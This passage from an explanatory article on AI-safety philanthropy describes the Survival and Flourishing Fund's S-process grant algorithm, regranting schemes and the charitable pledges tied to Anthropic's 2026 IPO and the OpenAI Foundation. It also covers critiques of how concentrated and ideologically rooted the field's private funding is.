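
The list covers only grants. It leaves out government spending, AI companies' spending on making their own systems safe, and donations made directly to charities, which is how most of the Singularity Institute's early donors gave. It also has no row for FLI, despite Buterin's gift.

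## How do large donors choose which AI-risk projects to fund?

Most large donors to AI safety let other people pick the projects. Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through a panel of advisers that changes every year, and an algorithm combines their views. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna rely mainly on the permanent staff of Coefficient Giving. Some donors also give budgets to regranters, who choose the grants themselves. Donors are mostly choosing whose judgment to trust, because each method depends on guesses about projects that may have no visible result for years.

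### How the S-process works

Tallinn's panel belongs to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which publishes grant recommendations but doesn't make grants itself. Tallinn, its funder in the 2025 and 2026 rounds, decides whether to pay. SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

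Each round has four to twelve recommenders. For every applicant they evaluate, they draw a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between, which must never rise. Then they read one another's notes, argue in meetings and adjust their curves. To weight the recommenders, Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each of them, showing how much he values each further dollar that person directs.

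In the simplest form of the rule for handing out the money, recommender *i* has directed *xᵢ* dollars so far, and applicant *j* has received *yⱼ* dollars from all recommenders together. *Fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) is the value the funder puts on the next dollar that *i* directs, and *Rᵢⱼ*(*yⱼ*) is the value *i* puts on the next dollar to *j*.

1. Pick the recommender with the highest *Fᵢ*(*xᵢ*).
2. Pick the applicant with the highest *Rᵢⱼ*(*yⱼ*) for that recommender.
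3. Give that applicant a small sum, add it to both *xᵢ* and *yⱼ*, and go back to step 1. Stop when the money runs out or nobody sees any value in spending more.

A recommender can't direct more money by exaggerating, because multiplying all their numbers by ten leaves the order unchanged and step 2 gives the same result. They have to persuade the funder instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $1 million to give away in steps of $100,000, with two recommenders, Ruth and Tom. The applicants are a laboratory, a policy group and a training course. The funder values Ruth's first $100,000 at 10 and Tom's at 6.5, and each figure falls by 1 every time that person directs another $100,000. Ruth and Tom value each successive $100,000 to an applicant like this:

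| | Laboratory | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 8.5, 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |

Ruth gets the first four turns because the funder values them at 10, 9, 8 and 7, and Tom's first turn at only 6.5. She gives to the laboratory twice. On her third turn she gives to the policy group, which she values at 8.5, compared with 8 for the laboratory. On her fourth she gives to the laboratory again. The funder values her fifth turn at only 6, so Tom goes next. He would have given to the policy group first, but Ruth's gift has lowered its value to him from 9 to 7, so he picks the course.

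If the funder comes to trust Tom more and raises his starting value from 6.5 to 9.5, Ruth and Tom take turns.

| Step | Tom starts at 6.5 | Tom starts at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth: laboratory | Ruth: laboratory |
| 2 | Ruth: laboratory | Tom: policy group |
| 3 | Ruth: policy group | Ruth: laboratory |
| 4 | Ruth: laboratory | Tom: course |
| 5 | Tom: course | Ruth: laboratory |
| 6 | Ruth: laboratory | Tom: policy group |
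| 7 | Tom: policy group | Ruth: laboratory |
| 8 | Ruth: laboratory | Tom: course |
| 9 | Tom: course | Ruth: laboratory |
| 10 | Ruth: laboratory | Tom: policy group |
| Laboratory receives | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Policy group receives | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Course receives | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The change lets Tom direct $200,000 more, but it moves only $100,000 from one applicant to another. Because Tom funds the policy group first, Ruth no longer has to, which reduces the laboratory's loss.

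The same overlap gives Ruth a way to cheat. If she had pretended in the first run that the policy group was worthless, Tom would have paid for it and she could have used all seven of her turns on the laboratory. The laboratory would have received $700,000, and the course would have lost $100,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and four-time recommender, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system to some extent, but he thinks they can't do it without being obvious. A funder who notices can give that recommender less weight.

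### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.3 million. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the sum for each recipient. Eight recipients got more than $1 million each, which together made up about a third of the total.

| Recipient | Work | Recommended | Part that depended on matching |
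|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI progress | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and policy | $1,635,000 | None |
| MIRI | Campaigning and policy research | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences | $1,500,000 | None |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The LessWrong site and a conference venue | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
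| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy research | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| PIBBSS | Bringing researchers from other sciences into AI safety | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

Eighteen of the recommendations were for less than $100,000. The amount a group receives can change quickly from year to year. The AI Futures Project, whose head co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, got four times the $505,000 listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

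The results also show how much Tallinn's weights matter. Six recommenders sat on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave behind. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom recommenders directed $14 million, or about $4.7 million per person, compared with $2.5 million per person on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. (An artificial recommender, which averaged everyone's curves, directed another $3.6 million.)

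A project needs only one enthusiastic recommender to get money from SFF. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $667,000 although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. SFF says this is intentional. The design protects unusual ideas from the timid committees that Yudkowsky complained about in 2000, but it also protects bad ideas. If each of twelve recommenders independently has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one will. The others can't veto it, so only Tallinn, who has the final say, can stop it.

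Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because the people who know the applicants best often work for them. Recommenders declare their connections at the start of a round, and the others vote on whether to recuse them. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, both sat on the Main Track in 2025. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, with only $46,000 from the Main Track. Lightcone Infrastructure's chief executive, Habryka, helped design the S-process. Neither case is evidence of favouritism, but SFF publishes only the sums by track, so outsiders can't see which recommender supported whom.

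About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, and each applicant chose its own rate. FAR AI, a safety research group, chose 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. MIRI chose dollar for dollar and had until the end of 2025 to raise $1,392,000, more than twice what it had received in donations in 2024. The algorithm favoured applicants who accepted matching terms, on the theory that the pledges would bring in new money. That theory is as open to doubt here as it was in the Singularity Institute's old matching drives.

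### Too many applications

SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Besides its main round, it announced rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The self-enhancement round would fund research on making people more capable so that they can keep pace with AI, an idea close to what the Extropians discussed in the 1990s. SFF expected to announce the main round's results in September and the others by the end of November.

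The main round attracted about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 the year before, and the recommenders struggled. One of them wrote a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the results were out. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. In one of those hours they had to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, at about 20 seconds per application. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals. That still leaves at most 36 minutes for each, including meetings. Mowshowitz regularly spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

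The complaint also describes how the curves can misstate what people believe, which makes the algorithm's results less reliable. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could usefully spend more than $1.7 million. When the critic objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A recommender who thought this might be about them said the original figures made more sense in context. The critic also suspected that several people had left the matching-pledge settings at their defaults.

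A harder problem is predicting what other donors will do, which affects how much a gift achieves. If Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would fully fund a group anyway, a gift from Tallinn mostly saves the foundation money. Recommenders often don't know the foundation's plans or how long an applicant's savings will last. Because the panel changes, nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

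SFF applicants wait about five months after the deadline for a decision, although some get money sooner through a separate scheme. SFF gives some feedback to successful applicants but none to the others. The critic still thought the grants were "moderately good", and probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) proposed a new funding platform with a round every three months, a shorter application, and no requirement that evaluators look at every proposal. The platform is open to donors besides Tallinn, who offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others matched it. Moskovitz planned to contribute about $5 million. The platform has since settled its first round of grants.

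When several donors like the same project, someone has to decide who pays for it. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* points out that investors want to be first into a good company, because early shares are cheap, whereas donors want to be last, because they can spend their money on something else if others have already paid. The platform therefore splits the cost in proportion to what each donor is giving that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $150,000 project, the first pays $100,000 and the second pays $50,000.

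Evaluators on the platform earn 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them, so an evaluator who attracts $5 million makes $100,000. The fee should encourage them to spend more time on the work, but it rewards them for winning donors' trust whether or not the grants work. The first evaluators included Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz and Habryka himself. Another, Caleb Parikh, runs two funds that planned to contribute about $2 million each. Donors may bring their own evaluators, which could make the group more varied, but those who don't will choose among people who mostly know one another and have read the same arguments for years.

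### Hits-based giving

Tuna and Moskovitz mostly use the more traditional method. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes it as giving a foundation money and general direction, leaving the details to its staff, and watching closely enough to step in if they go wrong. At Coefficient Giving, the staff choose a cause, then specialists in it look for people to fund, investigate them and recommend grants. The donors can reject a grant, but in practice the staff make most of the judgements.

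In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Coefficient, called its approach "hits-based giving". He compared it to venture capital and said he would support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if a success would be valuable enough. Staff could therefore fund projects even when they lacked strong evidence or could not fully justify the decision in writing. Peter Thiel had used the same reasoning about rare successes in 2010, but Coefficient has applied it with far more money and a professional staff.

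Good judgement in picking projects is hard to tell from bad. Suppose one team picks projects with a 1 in 10 chance of success and a worse team picks projects with a 1 in 50 chance. After ten grants, the better team has a 35 percent chance of having had no successes, and the worse team an 82 percent chance. A donor who judged them then could easily fire the wrong one. After fifty grants, the figures are about 0.5 percent and 36 percent, which makes the teams much easier to tell apart, but fifty grants may take years.

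The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a success. If AI never causes a catastrophe, nobody will know for certain which grants helped to prevent it. Staff can still check whether a grantee did what it promised and whether other researchers used the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also describes its process as hits-based giving, but it generally doesn't track what recipients do after a grant. This makes it hard for Tallinn to learn which recommenders deserve more weight.

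Karnofsky also openly accepted that funders who practise hits-based giving could not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, because people who understand a subject deeply tend to know one another. When his organisation made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Such disclosure lets outsiders discount a decision they distrust, but it doesn't give rejected competitors anyone else to appeal to.

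A permanent staff can follow a grantee for years, handle sensitive matters privately, coordinate with other funders and warn a group early that its money might stop. The critic of SFF thought it did most of these things badly. But SFF has more than one recommender, so an applicant whom one dislikes may still win over another. If Coefficient's specialists dislike an applicant, it loses the largest funder in the field. Coefficient's published grant descriptions usually give the sum and purpose but little of the reasoning, so outsiders learn little about why it funded one group and not a similar one. Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons will give him a second opinion, though for now it is tiny compared with what he gives through Coefficient.

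### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives someone else a budget, and that person can often approve grants without consulting anyone. The FTX Future Fund ran a large regranting programme before it collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has its own version, called Speculation Grants, mainly to distribute money faster. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks trusted "speculators", some of them anonymous, who can approve requests all year round. SFF says that most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. In April and May 2026, speculators approved more than $8 million.

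Grantors' budgets depend partly on whether the main panel agrees with them. Lightcone Commons uses a similar system, and Habryka gives the example of a $10,000 grant. If evaluators later allocate money to the same project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the rest. If they allocate nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to give next time, unless a donor tops it up. This discourages careless grants, but it also rewards grantors for guessing what the evaluators will like. A grantor who sees something that the usual evaluators tend to miss will run out of money sooner than one who misses the same things they do.

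Speculators and panels sometimes disagree. When the 2025 panel recommended $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, the institute had already been awarded $235,000 in speculation money, and it was allowed to keep the larger sum. Such excesses totalled $590,000 across all recipients, about 9 percent of the speculation money already paid out. This figure may understate the disagreement because it excludes any organisations the panel rejected entirely.

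Speculators also largely decide which applications SFF evaluates in its main round. Only applicants with a Speculation Grant are guaranteed a place, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A recommender can admit an applicant without a grant, but rarely does. A stranger with a good project therefore usually has to impress one of a fairly small group of speculators, whom many other applicants already know.

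Some funders treat connections to applicants as a qualification for evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure chose about five evaluators for an earlier programme, largely funded by Tallinn, for their reasoning ability and their "networks including applicants/references", according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Someone who has worked with an applicant knows things that an application form won't show, which is especially useful for small grants that don't justify a long investigation, but may also find it awkward to turn down a friend. On Lightcone Commons, donors can let the money for direct grants go out immediately, or they can accept a delay to review each grant themselves or have the platform's staff run through a checklist.

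## How much AI wealth is now promised to charity?

Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised charities and other public causes company shares worth about $300 billion at the November 2026 IPO price. The OpenAI Foundation already owns OpenAI shares worth at least $130 billion. Together these sums are more than 200 times what funders expect to spend on AI safety this year. But few of the shares have funded grants yet, the largest promise isn't binding, and the donors have earmarked very little for AI safety.

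### The founders' 80 percent

Some of Anthropic's founders were interested in philanthropy long before they had much to give. As doctoral students, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan shared a car to an academic fellowship's event. According to Pollard, Kaplan recalls that they spent the ride discussing how to identify the charities that do the most good. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his own donation.

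In January 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that he and his six co-founders would each give away 80 percent of their stakes in Anthropic. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought people getting rich from AI had a duty to do something about it.

Reports of the pledge's size differ because they use different share prices. The founders own about 1.69 billion shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued these shares at $99.3 billion, using the price investors paid in the last private funding round, about $59 a share. That made the pledged 80 percent worth $79.4 billion. Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83. At that price, 80 percent of the same holding is worth $112 billion, the figure in most reports since.

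The share price has moved a good deal since then. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $96 by soon after midday, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. The following week they dropped as low as $73.85, well below the offer price, before closing at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then fell back to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

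The table applies these prices to the founders' pledge and to Anthropic's own charitable fund, which holds a fixed number of shares.

| Share price | Date | Founders' pledge (about 1.35 billion shares) | Public Benefit Fund (846.8 million shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $59 | Last private funding round | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 | Offer price, 18 November | $112 billion | $70 billion |
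| $73.85 | Low, late November | $100 billion | $63 billion |
| $106.45 | Close, 30 November | $144 billion | $90 billion |
| $114.44 | Morning of 4 December | $155 billion | $97 billion |

The pledge gained about $42 billion in value between the share sale and that morning in December, although the founders hadn't promised any more shares. That gain is more than 20 times this year's expected spending on AI safety, but a bad month on the stock market could erase it.

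### How firm is the pledge?

In filings before the sale, Anthropic described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else.

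A charity could not go to court to collect the money, but this wording doesn't mean that the founders plan to back out. Companies write such filings to guard against lawsuits, and a firm promise of $112 billion would invite one if a founder later changed their mind.

Anthropic's founders have removed one common reason for holding on to shares, the loss of control that usually comes with selling them. Anthropic gave one special share to a company that the founders own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no claim on profits. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as they keep 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the stock market debut. A founder could therefore give away 98 percent and still help to run Anthropic, although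 a separate trust has the power to appoint most of the board.

Keeping the pledge would also leave the founders very rich. At the offer price, the 20 percent they haven't promised was worth about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's own promise is smaller than the founders' but further along. In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. By late November it had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, according to Faisal.

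Estimates of this stake vary too. Olson put it at $100 billion if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. At the offer price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, the fund's shares were worth $70 billion, while 5 percent of the company would have been worth $75 billion. The 5 percent refers to the shares that existed on 30 June, including those that staff and others had a right to receive, and Anthropic has issued more since. By early December the company was worth roughly $2 trillion, so Olson's figure is now about right.

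The board can also choose to add another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund's original 5 percent would be worth $50 billion at that value. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion, and the extra 2 percent would bring the total to $105 billion.

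The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it doesn't have to file public tax returns or make the 5 percent annual payout required of private foundations, which would be $3.5 billion on $70 billion. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that the company keeps control of the decisions and that "transparency is voluntary" (eNCA, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and that it chose this structure so it could switch between kinds of giving.

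For now, the shares have moved from one part of Anthropic to another. They will leave its control only when the fund gives them away or sells them and gives away the proceeds. The fund could also wait for dividends, if Anthropic ever pays any. In ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026), Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract".

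### Matching the staff's gifts

Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of stock. For early hires, the company could donate three shares for each one they gave, so a gift of $1 million in shares sent $4 million to charity. Later hires get less generous terms. The company told Olson that about half its employees take part, which would be around 2,600 people.

The shares Anthropic adds carry no votes, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an outsider, so a charity should get the full market price. The other shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

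Anthropic's match probably brings in more new money than the Singularity Institute's matching drives did, because Anthropic has no obvious reason to give shares to an employee's chosen charity unless the employee donates too.

Anthropic says that its fund, the founders' pledges and the matching programme will together dedicate about a fifth of its shares to the public good. The fund holds 5 percent and the founders have promised about 8 percent. That leaves roughly 7 percent for employees' gifts and the company's match, or nearly $100 billion at the offer price. This estimate is rough because "about a fifth" is imprecise. If the true total is 18 percent, the gifts and match would be worth closer to $70 billion.

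Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, including Daffy. Employees can't take back shares they have put into these funds, so their gifts are more binding than the founders' pledge. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the money may then stay in the funds for years before going to charity.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a charity that already owns its shares, and nobody can revoke the gift. Its 26 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to eNCA.

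That figure is probably out of date. It implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, but in March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. At that valuation, a 26 percent stake would have been worth about $222 billion, or somewhat less if OpenAI's sale of new shares reduced the foundation's percentage. OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in October, so its shares have no daily market price.

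When OpenAI restructured, its foundation said it would commit $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". The second covers protection against risks from AI and is the closest thing to an earmark for AI safety among these promises. But the foundation didn't say how it would divide the money or by when it would spend it.

Its grants have been small by comparison. It had given about $130 million to AI safety by mid-2026, and even the $250 million expected for the year would be less than 0.2 percent of its assets. A private foundation with $130 billion would have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year across all its causes.

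After Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" and pledged one SpaceX share to every American child in 2027. eNCA values the pledge at $10.5 billion, none of which would pay for AI research.

### Turning shares into grants

The founders' pledge and the fund together cover about 2.2 billion shares, more than twice the 980 million that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold in the company's stock market debut, the largest on record. Selling them all within a few months would push the price down, so the donors will have to sell over years or give shares to charities, which would then face the same problem.

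Charities also need time to use large sums well. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. One was supplying the phones, which it sells to recipients for about $15, usually out of the first payment. This year it found investors to help it supply many more.

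In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more money to become available for that kind of work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

These preparations are mostly for causes other than AI. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new money was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has already spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, told AFP that charities that knew the donors before they became rich have the best chances. That should help AI safety groups, since many of their staff already know people at Anthropic.

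### How much could go to AI safety?

Anthropic's announcement doesn't suggest that its fund will be a major source of money for AI safety research. The company said it would keep its own research on AI safety and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) in the main business, because that work has commercial as well as public value. It described the fund as a way to do new things, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or giving money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example was helping workers who lose out because of AI, for which it has separately committed $200 million.

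However, the announcement does not forbid grants to outside safety researchers. The only uses it rules out for the shares are lobbying and political giving. This could exclude MIRI's campaigning, for example, but would not exclude a laboratory that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

The founders have given only hints about their own plans. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in May that she expected the company's success to lead to more support for disease research and for sharing prosperity around the world. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said at least one founder will soon donate to a government-backed savings programme for children. Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which makes gifts to AI safety likely, but effective altruists also give a lot to global health and animal welfare.

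So little of this money is earmarked that the amount going to AI safety can only be estimated under different assumptions. At the offer price and OpenAI's 2025 valuation, the founders' pledge, the fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake come to about $312 billion. At 5 percent a year, their owners would give away $15.6 billion annually. Up to 2024, Open Philanthropy gave about 12 percent of its money to AI safety. If the new donors gave the same share, they would provide about $1.9 billion a year, enough to double the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. If they gave a fifth, roughly the share Coefficient has reached since, the figure would be $3.1 billion. If they gave 2 percent, it would be about $300 million, less than Coefficient committed in August alone.

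Employees' gifts might matter more to the field than one would expect from their total. Several thousand donors who work on AI are more likely than the fund's managers to know small research groups personally, and they can give without waiting for the company. Their money could still go to a fairly narrow set of recipients, because many of the donors trust the same advisers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would take over the work of improving AI. Good called the likely result an intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. If the plan succeeds, the promised shares may become extremely valuable, but much of the money for making superhuman AI safe could arrive after it has been built. A donor who thinks superhuman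 AI is close therefore has a reason to sell early, even at the risk of missing a higher price.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The most widely quoted estimate of coming donations is from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 blog post, she calculated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Pollard calls this "napkin math". The estimate depends on the companies keeping their value and the owners giving as they intend.

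The estimate also assumes fairly quick giving. A fifth of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $130 billion come to $430 billion. To give away $37 billion a year, the owners would have to spend 8.6 percent of that annually. The law generally requires private foundations to spend 5 percent, which here would be $21.5 billion. If the shares stopped rising in value, the money would last a little under twelve years at Ransohoff's pace. The estimate is still not unreasonable, because the OpenAI Foundation's stake is probably worth more than $130 billion and other companies' owners may give too.

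Americans give roughly $600 billion a year to charity, so an extra $37 billion would raise the total by about 6 percent. Just 5 percent of that extra money, $1.85 billion, would be about as much as the whole AI safety field expects to receive this year.

Companies that build AI spend much more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment, according to company plans that Fortune reported in October. Ransohoff's $37 billion would cover about 18 days of that spending, and this year's AI safety grants would cover less than one. The comparison is a little unfair, since safety research doesn't need to match developers' data centres one for one, and the companies hope to earn their money back. Still, philanthropy won't keep up with investment now, just as it didn't after Musk and others founded OpenAI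 expecting that it would.

### Carnegie, Rockefeller and the full safe

Ransohoff calls the new money a "third wave" of American philanthropy, after the industrial fortunes of the late nineteenth century and the internet fortunes of recent decades. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, divides the history similarly. He told Pollard that the modern foundation began in the first wave, when John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie set up permanent institutions to deal with the causes of social problems. Technology donors around 2000 relied more on data and took more risks.

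Carnegie is the usual standard for a sincere donor. In 1889 he wrote that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", and by his death he had given away about $350 million, the bulk of his fortune. He put the remainder in a trust that still makes grants. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little apart from $1 million to found a university. Both men made their fortunes in the same era, so being part of a "wave" doesn't tell us much about how much any one rich person will give.

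Soskis thinks few technology executives have followed Carnegie's example and "actually managed to empty the safe". The best-known modern promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the Pledge isn't legally binding. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* that even the Pledge falls short of Carnegie's standard. Peter Thiel has called the Pledge an "Epstein-adjacent fake boomer club". Anthropic's founders have promised a larger share of their wealth than the Pledge asks for, but their promise isn't binding either.

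A donor's fortune can grow faster than they give it away, even if they break no promise. At the offer price, the average Anthropic founder had shares worth about $20 billion. Suppose the price rises 10 percent a year and the founder gives away 5 percent of the remaining shares each year. After ten years, the founder has donated two fifths of the shares but is worth $31 billion, over 50 percent more than at the start. Giving away the full 80 percent at that pace would take more than thirty years.

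Soskis still sees reason to think AI donors will be different. They believe the technology brings both "extreme peril" and great promise, so they should feel more urgency to give than people who made their money from steel or software. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, also expects them to give faster, because they are younger and can already see what AI is doing. His company makes money from such donors, so he may be too optimistic. The first real test of his prediction for most of Anthropic's employees will come in spring 2027, when they can sell or give away the bulk of their shares.

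## What are the objections to private donors steering this field?

Critics on the left mostly accuse rich donors of helping to build a dangerous technology for bad reasons, while critics on the right accuse them of trying to stop a useful one. Some political theorists worry less about AI than about the power that large gifts give to unelected people. Many of the donors own shares in AI companies, and one early donor was the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Promises made around Anthropic's stock market debut make most of these complaints more pressing, because they would put far more money under the control of people who got rich from AI.

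### The charge of eugenics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres asked why so many organisations are trying to build AGI. They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and merging with technology), rationalism (roughly, the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority).

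Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century British and American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and transhumanists want to improve it with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. According to Gebru and Torres, the old prejudices about race, class, sex and disability are still common among people building AGI, and the systems they build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity makes it harder to hold the builders responsible.

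The field's funding history supports part of this. Yudkowsky announced his mailing list for millionaires to the Extropians, Bostrom sent his racist email to the same forum, and Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit. Epstein is the extreme case among donors. Stewart, Goldstein and Silver-Greenberg reported in *Jeffrey Epstein Hoped to Seed Human Race With His DNA* (2019) that he told scientists and others he wanted to impregnate women at his New Mexico ranch, though there is no evidence that he carried out the plan.

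But we can't infer what people want now from a shared origin. Governments committed the worst crimes of eugenics by forcibly sterilising people, whereas most transhumanists want people to choose enhancements for themselves. Most of the money for AGI also came from outside transhumanism. Microsoft's first three investments in OpenAI totalled about 100 times the donations OpenAI says it raised, and Microsoft could hope for a large profit without having any view about improving the human race. Ideology explains the early money much better than the later money, but the early money still mattered because DeepMind and OpenAI might have started later without it.

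The seven movements also contain people who want opposite things. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, while Jed McCaleb, one of its past donors, is paying Astera to build AGI. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that both treat superhuman AI as what matters most, and so make it sound inevitable. But by that reasoning, almost nothing a donor in these circles did would count against the theory, except leaving the subject alone.

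Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can work out safety procedures for a system with a known job but not for one that is supposed to do everything. A donor could accept this advice and reject everything they say about eugenics. Holden Karnofsky, an effective altruist, had a similar worry in 2012 when he said he preferred AI "tools" to agents.

### Who decides which harms to study

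Gebru's research institute, DAIR, studies the poorly paid workers on whom the technology industry depends, according to Time. Critics fear that a few large donors will crowd out work like this. Doctoral students need stipends and young policy analysts need jobs, so both have a reason to choose topics the main funders like, even if no funder tells them what to conclude.

The money is concentrated. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By this measure, the grant-makers in the mid-2026 funder list score about 5,000 for 2025, almost entirely because of Coefficient Giving, and about 3,700 on the forecasts for 2026. Including government grants and AI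 companies' own spending would lower both scores, perhaps by a lot.

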